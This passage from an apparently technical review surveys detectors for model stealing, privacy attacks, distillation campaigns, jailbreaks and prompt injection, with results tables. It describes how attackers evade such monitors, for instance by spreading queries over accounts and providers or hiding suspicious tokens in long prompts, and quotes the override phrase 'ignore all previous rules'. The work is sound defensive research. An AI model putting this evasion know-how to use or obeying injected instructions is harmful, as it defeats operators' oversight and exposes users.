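An attack often takes hundreds of related queries, and the connection between them can be suspicious even when each query looks ordinary. Query-pattern defences look for these connections within one account or across a whole service. They don't read the protected model's activations, although some use activations from another network.

### Early detectors for model stealing

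*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first general detector for the theft of neural networks. For each new image, the detector measures the distance to the closest image the account has already sent. An honest user's distances tend to follow a bell curve, so PRADA runs a standard test for that shape and raises an alarm if the fit is poor. Thieves at the time made many queries by slightly altering a few images, which added a cluster of very short distances. PRADA detected all the attacks known at the time without a false alarm.

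Later model-stealing attacks used ordinary photographs from public collections as queries. Mei and colleagues found that PRADA's test barely separates these from honest users' queries, because the distances between unrelated photographs also look normally distributed.

VarDetect compares an account's queries with the model's training data instead of with each other. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) train a separate network to compress each image to 32 numbers. It learns from the protected model's training images and noisy versions of them, so that the two groups end up in different regions. VarDetect keeps each account's latest 100 queries and raises an alarm if their compressed versions are distributed too differently from those of the training images.

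Pal and colleagues also tested honest users who send things the model never learned to recognise, a case the D-ADD test left out. They trained models on half the classes in each of three datasets and had honest users send the other half, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. A single threshold admitted these users and still caught thieves who sent random noise, altered images or unrelated photographs. This is encouraging, but the unfamiliar signs came from the same dataset as the familiar ones, so they shared its style and picture quality.

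HODA measures how difficult each query is for the protected model. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, save copies of a classifier at intervals during its training. They then run each query through all the copies and record the point after which the label stays the same. If five copies answer "cat, dog, dog, dog, dog", the label settled at the second copy. Images like the training data usually settle early, while a thief's images usually settle late. HODA compares a user's histogram of settling points with a normal one:

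distance = 1 − correlation between the two histograms

The percentages below are invented. With five copies and 100 queries per user, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues set the threshold for CIFAR-10 at 0.044.

| Label settled at copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal queries | 70% | 15% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 0 |
| Honest user | 66% | 18% | 7% | 5% | 4% | 0.002 |
| Thief | 10% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% | 1.93 |

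They compared the three detectors on a CIFAR-10 model. The next table gives the percentage of attacking accounts that each one caught.

| Detector | Queries per account | Altered images | CIFAR-100 photographs | TinyImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100 | 0.7 | 16.6 |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100 | 73.8 | 100 |
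| HODA, 5 copies | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| HODA, 11 copies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

False positive rates were at most 0.15%, but the honest users in this test sent random selections of CIFAR-10's own test images, and real customers' queries vary more. HODA also depends on inside access, since only the operator has the saved copies. The operator must classify every query 5 or 11 times.

### How PrivMon recognises repeated queries

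*PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to attacks on the training data. It is based on the observation that label-only membership inference and model inversion both need long runs of similar queries, such as altered copies of one record or successive versions of a reconstructed face.

To find such runs, PrivMon passes each query through AlexNet, an older image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, and uses AlexNet's activations φ(x) as the query's features. A photograph and a slightly rotated copy have similar features. Comparing their pixels would work poorly because even a slight rotation changes most of them.

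Comparing every query with every earlier one would be slow, so PrivMon turns the features into a code of 2,048 bits. For each bit it draws a random vector *r* once and keeps it:

bit = 1 if r·φ(x) is positive, and 0 otherwise

Locality-sensitive hashing converts each feature vector into a binary code, in which each bit records which side of a random plane the vector lies on. Similar vectors fall on the same side of most planes, so their codes differ in few bits. If the angle between two vectors is θ, the expected share of differing bits is θ/180°.

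PrivMon keeps the codes of the latest 5,000 queries, finds the two closest to the new query's code, and averages their distances:

score = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

If the score is no higher than 350, PrivMon rejects the query before it reaches the model, or returns a random answer. The distance appears to be the number of differing bits, in which case 350 out of 2,048 corresponds to an angle of about 31°. Here is how PrivMon would treat a record and its rotated copies, with invented distances:

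| Query | Closest earlier query | Second closest | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 900 | 920 | 910 | answered |
| First rotated copy | 150 | 900 | 525 | answered |
| Second rotated copy | 150 | 210 | 180 | rejected |

The window contains queries from all users, so an attacker gains nothing by dividing the copies among several accounts. Slowing down helps only if the attacker is very patient. Suppose a service answers a million queries a day and an attack needs 50,000. If the attacker spreads them evenly over 30 days, one query in 600 belongs to the attack, and at least one window of 5,000 queries must contain nine or more of them. Sending only one attack query per window would take 250 days.

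### What PrivMon caught

PrivMon raised its first alarm after at most two attack queries, although the attacks needed up to tens of thousands. The table also shows results for Blacklight, an earlier detector that compares pixels. "Boundary search" is a membership inference attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that flips the label. Random guessing succeeds 50% of the time in membership inference and almost never in inversion.

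| Attack | Data | AUC, Blacklight | AUC, PrivMon | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PrivMon | Harmless queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary search | CIFAR-10 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 85.2% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Boundary search | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 95.5% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Shifted copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.502 | 0.882 | 79.3% | 53.5% | 1.9% |
| Shifted copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.501 | 0.879 | 91.6% | 73.9% | 4.5% |
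| Rotated copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.548 | 0.948 | 80.8% | 50.0% | 1.6% |
| Rotated copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.951 | 93.8% | 57.3% | 3.8% |
| Inversion | FaceScrub | 0.524 | 0.697 | 65.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Inversion | CelebA | 0.528 | 0.926 | 89.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |

PrivMon's AUCs of 0.95 for rotated copies and 0.88 for shifted copies are near the limit for a method that matches each query against earlier ones. The rotation attack sends 11 versions of each record and the shifting attack sends five. The first version has no earlier copy to match, so it should score like an ordinary image. If every later version scored as more suspicious than every ordinary image, the AUC would be 10/11 + ½ × 1/11, or 0.95, for rotations and 4/5 + ½ × 1/5, or 0.90, for shifts.

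The versions that get through can still help an attacker, because the gap attack requires only one label. This may be why the shifting attack on CIFAR-100 still succeeded 73.9% of the time.

The inversion results probably overstate the protection, because Ko and colleagues assume that the attacker gives up once PrivMon rejects the queries. Blacklight's AUC on FaceScrub was close to chance, yet under the same assumption it cut the attack's success rate to 6%, lower than with PrivMon. The early queries in this attack are so similar that almost any detector stops it at the start. An attacker who got past that stage would face much weaker detection.

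Ko and colleagues also tested PrivMon against attackers who knew how it worked. It missed 90–98% of the attack queries from some of them. A window of 100,000 queries reduced the share missed to 9–30%, but PrivMon then rejected 5–10% of harmless queries. Another informed attacker was still right about membership 81% of the time on CIFAR-100, compared with 97% without the defence.

Harmless repetition could also cause false alarms. A customer who crops a photograph and resubmits it a few times would look like an attacker, and so would the fixed car-park camera that HiddenLayer's second distance is meant to let through. Ko and colleagues want PrivMon to flag similar video frames, because an attacker can use them in place of altered copies. In their tests, an attack using such frames was right 87–91% of the time. An operator with many video customers would probably have to exempt those customers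 and accept the risk.

PrivMon looks for patterns across queries but also uses activations, so query-pattern and activation-based defences overlap. Its activations come from AlexNet, not the protected model, which lets a security company run it without access to that model. The comparison with Blacklight is good evidence that a neural network's features work better than pixels for this purpose, but Ko and colleagues didn't test whether the protected model's own features would work better still. AlexNet's features can't reveal whether the protected model has memorised a record. PrivMon handles only images, and extending it to text would need a different network.

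### What an AI company can see in its traffic

The operator of a large language model also has evidence beyond the queries. Much of the evidence that exposed the 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from outside the prompts. In the campaign Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, accounts sent traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic identified the companies behind the accounts from IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

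MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges. Timing was also a useful signal, because MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A detector that examines one query at a time would miss these patterns, whether or not it uses activations.

Since Anthropic doesn't say what information its classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting take in, the report is not evidence for or against monitoring activations.

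Later campaigns differed widely in how visible they were. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, enough for a simple count to detect. According to Khilar, all these accounts used one fixed prompt. Another campaign forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests a day per account, too few to stand out by volume.

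A company can also see only the part of a campaign that reaches it. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe operations that deliberately use several AI providers and resellers to avoid detection at any single point. Sharing account and network data between providers might fix this, but better analysis of one provider's queries would not.

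Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning, which the model produces before its answer. This is mainly an output-based defence, so the fall is weak evidence that detection works. Reasoning has become a common target, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attempt to extract it from OpenAI's models.

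### Comparing batches of prompts with ordinary traffic

If account data doesn't reveal a campaign, the operator can still check whether a large batch of prompts resembles ordinary traffic. The detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 does this with 1,500 prompts at a time. A sentence encoder, which is a small language model, first turns each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning. The detector then measures the similarity of two vectors as

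k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the detector averages over four values of it. To compare incoming traffic T with a batch of benign prompts B, it computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure that VarDetect also uses:

MMD² = average k within T + average k within B − 2 × average k between T and B

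The averages within each batch exclude each prompt's similarity to itself. If T and B come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and MMD² is about 0. Suppose instead that T consists of medical questions, and that the average similarity is 0.6 within T, 0.4 within the benign prompts in B, and 0.3 between the two batches. Then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

MMD can detect differences that the Fréchet formula misses. In the earlier example of queries split between −1 and +1, the Fréchet distance is 0, but MMD² with σ = 1 is about 0.04.

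The operator sets the threshold using only benign prompts, comparing many pairs of benign batches and taking the 95th percentile of the results. This should produce false alarms on about 5% of benign batches, but the measured rate was only 0.3%. This is probably because the detector averages each new batch's score over 20 benign batches, which removes some of the random variation found in the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

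Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, with attack prompts making up 5% to 100% of a batch. They adapted several older methods to the same vectors. One of these, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a prompt is from the benign average, allowing for how much benign prompts normally vary. SEAT detects pairs of very similar queries.

| Detector | Harmless batches flagged | Caught at 5% attack prompts | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
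|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

PRADA did even worse in its original form, raising an alarm for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers. Normal distances between images are therefore a poor guide to normal distances between texts.

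MMD needs large batches when attack prompts are rare. On five of the combinations, it caught 93.6% of batches with 10% attack prompts when each batch had 1,500 prompts, but only 4.8% when each had 100. The operator therefore has to pool accounts, and can't tell from an alarm which of them are responsible. The benign prompts also have to be clean. When 5% of them came from attackers, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless batches.

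In many of the combinations tested, honest users all sent text for one narrow task, such as classifying film reviews, while the attacker sent sentences based on Wikipedia. This is a fair model of a small specialised service, but a general chatbot receives a much wider range of prompts, and the mix changes from week to week.

Khilar tested an MMD detector on real chatbot traffic, where it performed much worse. Its threshold was meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, but it gave them in 11.6%. It caught 60% of simulated campaigns that used questions from a maths dataset and 32% of those that used a coding dataset.

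### The most coordinated honest users set the limit

Ordinary users often act together without meaning to. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework before a deadline, and a company's accounts may all send prompts from one template. A monitor that searches for coordinated groups will therefore find some every week, even when nobody is stealing anything. Khilar calls the resulting limit the benign-coordination barrier. Let B be the score that the most distinctive honest group exceeds in only 1% of weeks. If the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor detects a campaign only when

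campaign's score > B

Suppose the most coordinated honest group usually scores between 4 and 7, and exceeds 8 in only 1% of weeks. If the alarm threshold is set at 8, a campaign that scores 9 triggers it but one that scores 7 doesn't, however strange it looks by itself. A group of students sometimes looks just as strange.

Khilar studied this with WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT, treating each anonymised IP address as an account. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks, then froze the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks. Each simulated campaign had 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week. No account sent an unusual number of queries. In the development weeks, monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of campaigns.

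Khilar's most robust monitor describes each account by a vector *y*, which represents how its topics differ from ordinary traffic in the previous four weeks. After removing changes that affect everyone that week, it compares every pair of accounts *a* and *b*:

R(a, b) = yₐ·y_b / (‖yₐ‖ ‖y_b‖)

R is close to 1 if both accounts differ from ordinary traffic in the same way. The monitor sets R(a, a) to 0 so that one person's unusual hobby can't count as coordination. It then picks out a group of accounts that differ from ordinary traffic in similar ways and compares the group's score with the scores of groups from past weeks. FDINet's collusion test also compares accounts in pairs, but it doesn't adjust for how similar honest users normally are.

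The table shows how often two versions of the monitor raised an alarm in the 17 test weeks. The simpler version gives more weight to accounts that are unusual by themselves.

| Traffic | Simpler version | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Campaign using a public maths dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same campaign, partly disguised | 0% | 57% |
| Campaign designed to be as hard to detect as possible | 0% | 4% |
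| Ten harmless accounts working through a maths test | 87% | 100% |

The pairwise version did better still on the partly disguised campaign when Khilar used a different sentence encoder (89%) or monitored all of a week's eligible accounts together (96%). The last row confirms, with data from later weeks, that the monitor can't distinguish evaluators from thieves, so someone has to investigate each alarm. The false alarm rates are also uncertain because the test lasted only 17 weeks. Khilar points out that even a monitor with no false alarms in 24 weeks could have a true rate of about 12%.

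The campaigns' accounts also made up 14–50% of those monitored, whereas a campaign of 50 accounts would make up only 0.05% of a service with 100,000. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. Coordination among honest users can also change over time. By one measure, it was about twice as high in the test weeks as in the development weeks.

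Staying hidden made the collected answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small language model on the answers each campaign would have collected. With 3,000 queries, the easily detected campaign improved the model's score on a maths test by 10.4 percentage points, while the best undetected one improved it by 4.4, or 42% as much. The result comes from one model and one test, and it doesn't apply to thieves who resell access, since their customers supply natural and useful prompts.

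Query patterns seem most useful when the operator already has some evidence from account data. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of the accounts in a campaign, it found 96–100% of all the campaign's accounts. This was a favourable test, because the monitor was also given the number of accounts to find, and its threshold was chosen using the correct answers. The result still suggests that an operator could reasonably start with a few accounts that share a payment card, then look for others that ask about the same things in the same way.

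### Testing defences against several attacks

Detectors that succeed against one attack can fail against another. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a benchmark with six model-stealing attacks and ten defences, including MMD, PRADA and SEAT. They tested these three detectors on two attacks, SeqKD and QEDKS, each with 1,000 queries in batches of 50. SeqKD takes its questions from a fixed pool, 80% of which are real chatbot prompts. QEDKS starts with three questions and expands them into 498 questions from templates and 499 follow-ups.

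| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Harmless batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

The test used only four harmless batches, so PRADA's 25% is a single false alarm, and the zeros for MMD and SEAT are compatible with true false-alarm rates of up to 53%. Small batches may also have put MMD at a disadvantage, since it normally uses 1,500 prompts. But the difference between the two attacks is too large to dismiss, and it fits Khilar's finding that one set of real users' prompts is hard to tell from another.

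The attack that the detectors missed was not clearly less useful to a thief. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues used each attack to train Llama 3.1 8B on answers from the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The SeqKD copy averaged 61.1% on six standard tests, and the QEDKS copy averaged 59.1%.

The other defences were also unreliable. Three methods that make answers less useful for training, including anti-distillation sampling, lowered a copy's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in the best case and by about one point or less in every other case. Three more put a hidden statistical mark in the answers, which the owner can later look for in a suspected copy. One of them, Radioactivity, gave a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for a QEDKS copy trained on marked answers and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ for a copy trained on unmarked answers, so an owner using this test would have wrongly found strong evidence of a mark in the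 second copy.

The tenth defence, DuFFin, compares a suspected copy's answers to 508 test questions with the original model's. It usually ranked real copies below unrelated models, with an AUC of 0.167. The test was hard because the highest-scoring "unrelated" model was a smaller model from the same Qwen 2.5 family as the original. DuFFin may have detected similarity between models in the same family that had nothing to do with theft.

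The answer-changing methods may have had small effects partly because the copies learned so little in the first place. The SeqKD copy of Llama averaged 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. Khilar saw something similar with a small model that could already do some maths. It gained 9.8 points from 100 queries and nothing more from 900, apparently because it was only learning how to format its answers. A defence can't take much away when the copy gains so little, so the benchmark is a weak test of how well these methods would work if the copy were learning a new skill.

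## What the privacy results imply for detecting other attacks

The probes for context extraction could flag an attack before the model wrote anything, and probes for jailbreaks and prompt injections might do the same. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else.

### A warning before the answer

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues describe a jailbreak detector called Sentinel, which reads the activation of the prompt's last token at several layers. To choose the layers, they train a small neural network on each layer's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then disguise harmful prompts in various ways and record how each network responds. Layers whose networks respond alike are redundant,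 so they keep only five to eight whose networks respond differently. A final small network classifies the prompt from the combined activations of these layers.

Using several layers helps because a disguise that hides an attack at one layer may not hide it at another. In Qwen3-4B, for example, probes on the early layers detected one disguise well, while probes on the last layers mostly missed it. Disguises that changed a prompt's apparent purpose cut the model's refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of the middle-layer probes by only 6%. A model's activations can therefore show that a request is harmful even when the model answers it.

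Sentinel adds about 50 milliseconds per prompt, which is far longer than NeuroFilter's fraction of a millisecond but still too short for most users to notice. The table shows the percentage of harmful texts Sentinel caught at three false positive rates.

| Test texts | Llama 3.1 8B: 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Qwen3-8B: 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
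| I2P | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MMA | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled | 2.8 | 25.3 | 34.2 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 26.9 |

The first three sets contain prompts for image generators, many of them sexual or violent, and resemble Sentinel's training data. That data consisted of 1,000 harmful descriptions of explicit pictures from the web and 1,000 harmless sentences about the warmth and comfort of home life, written by an OpenAI model. Liu and colleagues gave the two groups a similar structure, but a detector could still do well by learning to recognise descriptions of cosy domestic scenes.

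Sentinel did much worse on Labelled, a dataset of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text. Its reported accuracy of about 84% is no better than it would get by flagging everything, because about 84% of the texts are harmful. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged 91–100% of the neutral texts, depending on the model.

The false positive rates in the table are also less certain than they look. For most of the models, the SneakyPrompt results imply that the test used only about 200 harmless texts. Zero false alarms among 200 texts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, so this test can't show that Sentinel works at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

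The test closest to real jailbreaks uses a public benchmark of 5,000 prompts. Sentinel's accuracy was 91.2%, while three other detectors that read the model's internals scored at most 72%. However, Liu and colleagues describe all 5,000 prompts as jailbreaks, while *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) lists what appears to be the same collection as only 40% malicious. If 91.2% is the share of all prompts, malicious and harmless, that Sentinel classified correctly, the result is good. But Liu and colleagues also write that the probes on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 91.1% of the prompts as unsafe. If 60% of the prompts are harmless, the probes flagged at least 85% of the harmless ones. A false positive rate for this test would settle the question, but they don't report one.

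### Attempted and successful injections

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, published in October 2026, compares five internal signals for detecting prompt injection on Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. Each model received 2,000 prompts that combined a trusted task, such as summarising a document, with outside text containing an injected instruction. Another language model judged twice whether each answer had materially followed the injected instruction, and a further check resolved disagreements. Quoting or refusing the instruction didn't count as following it. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma.

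The study then measured how well each signal distinguished the successful attacks, and separately the failed ones, from the same 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. The table gives the AUCs.

| Signal | What it measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | whether the last token's activation resembles those of injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
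| J-Lens | whether the activations point towards attack-related words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | how much attention moves away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | whether outside text looks like a system instruction inside the model | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | whether the activation before the answer shows contact with an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

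PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost the same overall AUC on Qwen (0.793 and 0.794), so an ordinary benchmark would rate them as equally good. But PIShield mostly detects attacks that fail, while Attention Tracker mostly detects attacks that work. Attention Tracker is therefore a much better choice for an operator who wants to stop compromised answers.

One likely reason is that a blatant instruction such as "ignore all previous rules" is easy for a probe to detect and for the model to reject. A subtler instruction leaves a weaker sign of an attack but may influence the answer more. Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring that influence because it tracks where the model gets information as it prepares to answer. The training labels can't be the whole explanation, because the exposure probe also learned to detect whether an injection was present, yet it separates successful attacks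 better.

Differences in wording between successful and failed attacks could also explain the pattern. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks came from a single recipe for rewriting failed attacks, so a signal could score well by responding to the recipe. Qwen showed the same pattern even though only 53 of its 800 successful attacks came from that recipe, so the recipe is unlikely to be the main cause. The study also adapted the five methods to a common format, so its scores may not reflect how well each works in its original form.

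Other results it cites also show that detecting an injection is different from predicting whether it will succeed. A detector called BASIS had an AUC of 1.000 for telling whether an injection was present, but the same score had an AUC of 0.707 for predicting which attacks would work. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953. In another experiment, researchers examined 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still failed to act defensively.

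The privacy probes differ in the same way: NeuroFilter detects forbidden requests, while the system-prompt probe predicts leaks.

When an AI agent acts through other software, a detector can also use the agent's log to tell whether an attack worked. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small network to label each step in these logs as benign, hijacked, the entry point of an injection, or a resisted injection. The network detected 98.5% of compromised runs and flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted. It doesn't need access to activations, so it also works with closed models, but it can't block the first harmful action because it only examines actions that have already happened.

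A shortcut in the test data may have raised DriftNet's overall detection score. The logs come from invented companies and users, and someone who knew only which invented setting a log came from could correctly guess 87% of the time whether it was compromised. The network could use the same shortcut, because the text it reads includes those names. The shortcut probably doesn't explain how accurately DriftNet locates hijacked steps.

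### How wording and format can produce a near-perfect AUC

DriftNet's related-work section cites *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, in which Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied this problem in activation probes. They tested an AI agent that operates websites by looking at screenshots, and added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each of 80 tasks. They then trained a linear probe on the activations of the agent's model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 20 new tasks, the probe separated screenshots with the banner from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998.

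They then changed the banner's contents and kept its size, position and colour the same. They didn't retrain the probe.

| Contents of the banner | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled letters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box with no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

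The probe couldn't tell a malicious instruction from gibberish. During training, every attack had a banner and no clean screenshot did, so the probe could get the right answers by detecting a banner with writing on it. The AUC of 0.718 against harmless instructions suggests the words may have mattered a little, but this comparison used only five harmless instructions and 20 pairs of screenshots.

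Li and colleagues also hid instructions in the text of web pages and in the results of software tools, which the probe detected with AUCs of 0.705 and 0.771 respectively. A classifier that used only the step number, the task length, the prompt length and the difference in length from the clean version scored 1.000 on both. If an injection adds 30 tokens, the difference is 30 for the attacked prompt and 0 for every clean prompt, so a threshold of 1 would separate them perfectly regardless of their content.

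This classifier would be useless in practice because a real monitor has no clean version to compare with, but it shows that a perfect score on this test is not evidence of detecting malicious content. When Li and colleagues compared the injections with harmless additions of similar length, the probe's AUC fell to about 0.36, so it usually rated the harmless text as more suspicious. The confounded membership benchmarks had the same flaw, since classifiers could score well on them using only dates and topics.

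### Moving to a new dataset

Researchers often build a benchmark by joining existing datasets, some of which contain only attacks and others only harmless text. A probe can then learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Fomin combined 18 datasets, containing about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained linear probes on the activations of four models. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones.

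The probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when every dataset contributed both training and test examples. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin trained the probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, for each dataset in turn. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Another classifier, using the same activations, correctly identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time.

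Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others. On one collection of attempts to extract a password from a system prompt, it fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. On ordinary office emails from Enron, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so a probe that hadn't trained on these emails flagged about 17% of them as attacks. Results also varied by model. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of one unfamiliar set of injections against AI agents, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of them.

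Fomin tried removing the directions in the activations that identified the dataset, but this lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, so those directions seem to contain some information about attacks as well. Six other standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

The password result suggests that some of what a probe learns from other attacks carries over to context extraction. But reading activations isn't always better than classifying text, even when the operator can do it. Meta's PromptGuard 2, a text classifier, caught every extraction attempt and flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts, while the probe, at a cautious threshold, caught 69% and flagged 3.7%. PromptGuard 2 may have been trained on similar examples. For instructions hidden in outside documents, the probe caught 53% and PromptGuard 2 caught 37%, though the probe raised more false alarms.

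### Finding a few suspicious words in a long prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed monitors that Google now runs on Gemini. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, which could reach a million tokens.

The simplest design scores every token and takes the average:

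score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where xⱼ is the activation of token *j*. Suppose an attack contains 20 suspicious tokens that each score 5, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. If the attacker puts the same 20 tokens into 100,000 tokens of computer code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses them.

An attention probe gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important. But the weights must add up to 1, so a very long prompt can still dilute the effect of the few important tokens. The MultiMax design uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average. The rolling-window design is a compromise that computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

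The table gives error rates in per cent. Every probe except the one marked "long training" was trained only on short prompts. The last row is for a language model that reads each prompt and classifies it.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
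| Simple average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 |
| Attention, long training | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
| Attention, then highest token | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Rolling window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 |

Scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token, using a probe trained with attention, caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Among hundreds of thousands of tokens, at least one is likely to score high by chance, just as an honest account that makes many queries is likely to trigger at least one alarm. The rolling window removes most of these false alarms by requiring several nearby tokens to score high. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute.

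None of the designs handled every change. The rolling window still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, nearly ten times its rate for ordinary requests. These questions can look much like attacks, and they probably come from the customers who would be most annoyed by a false accusation.

A rolling window might also help with privacy. A memorisation probe that averages over a whole answer could miss a single phone number recited in a long report, while a probe that is applied to short stretches might find it. No one appears to have tested this.

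### Combining a probe with a language model

The rolling-window probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, so an operator can afford to use it on every request. The two also work well together. In the Gemini system's cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and the language model decides the rest:

- if the score is at or below a lower threshold, the request goes through;
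- if the score is at or above an upper threshold, the system flags it;
- if the score is between them, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.

Using the probe and sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and most of them overlap, so the safer conclusion is that the combination performs about as well as Flash for far less money. These comparisons use a weighted error that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack.

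The earlier example of a service with 100 attacks among a million queries shows why a second stage matters. At its error rates for short prompts, the probe would catch about 91 of the attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. If Flash then checked every alarm and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 84 real alarms and 21 false ones would remain. In practice, Flash is more likely than average to misclassify a request that the probe misclassified, so more false alarms would remain. Even a smaller reduction in false alarms would make the alarms much more useful.

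### Ordinary requests with a hidden purpose

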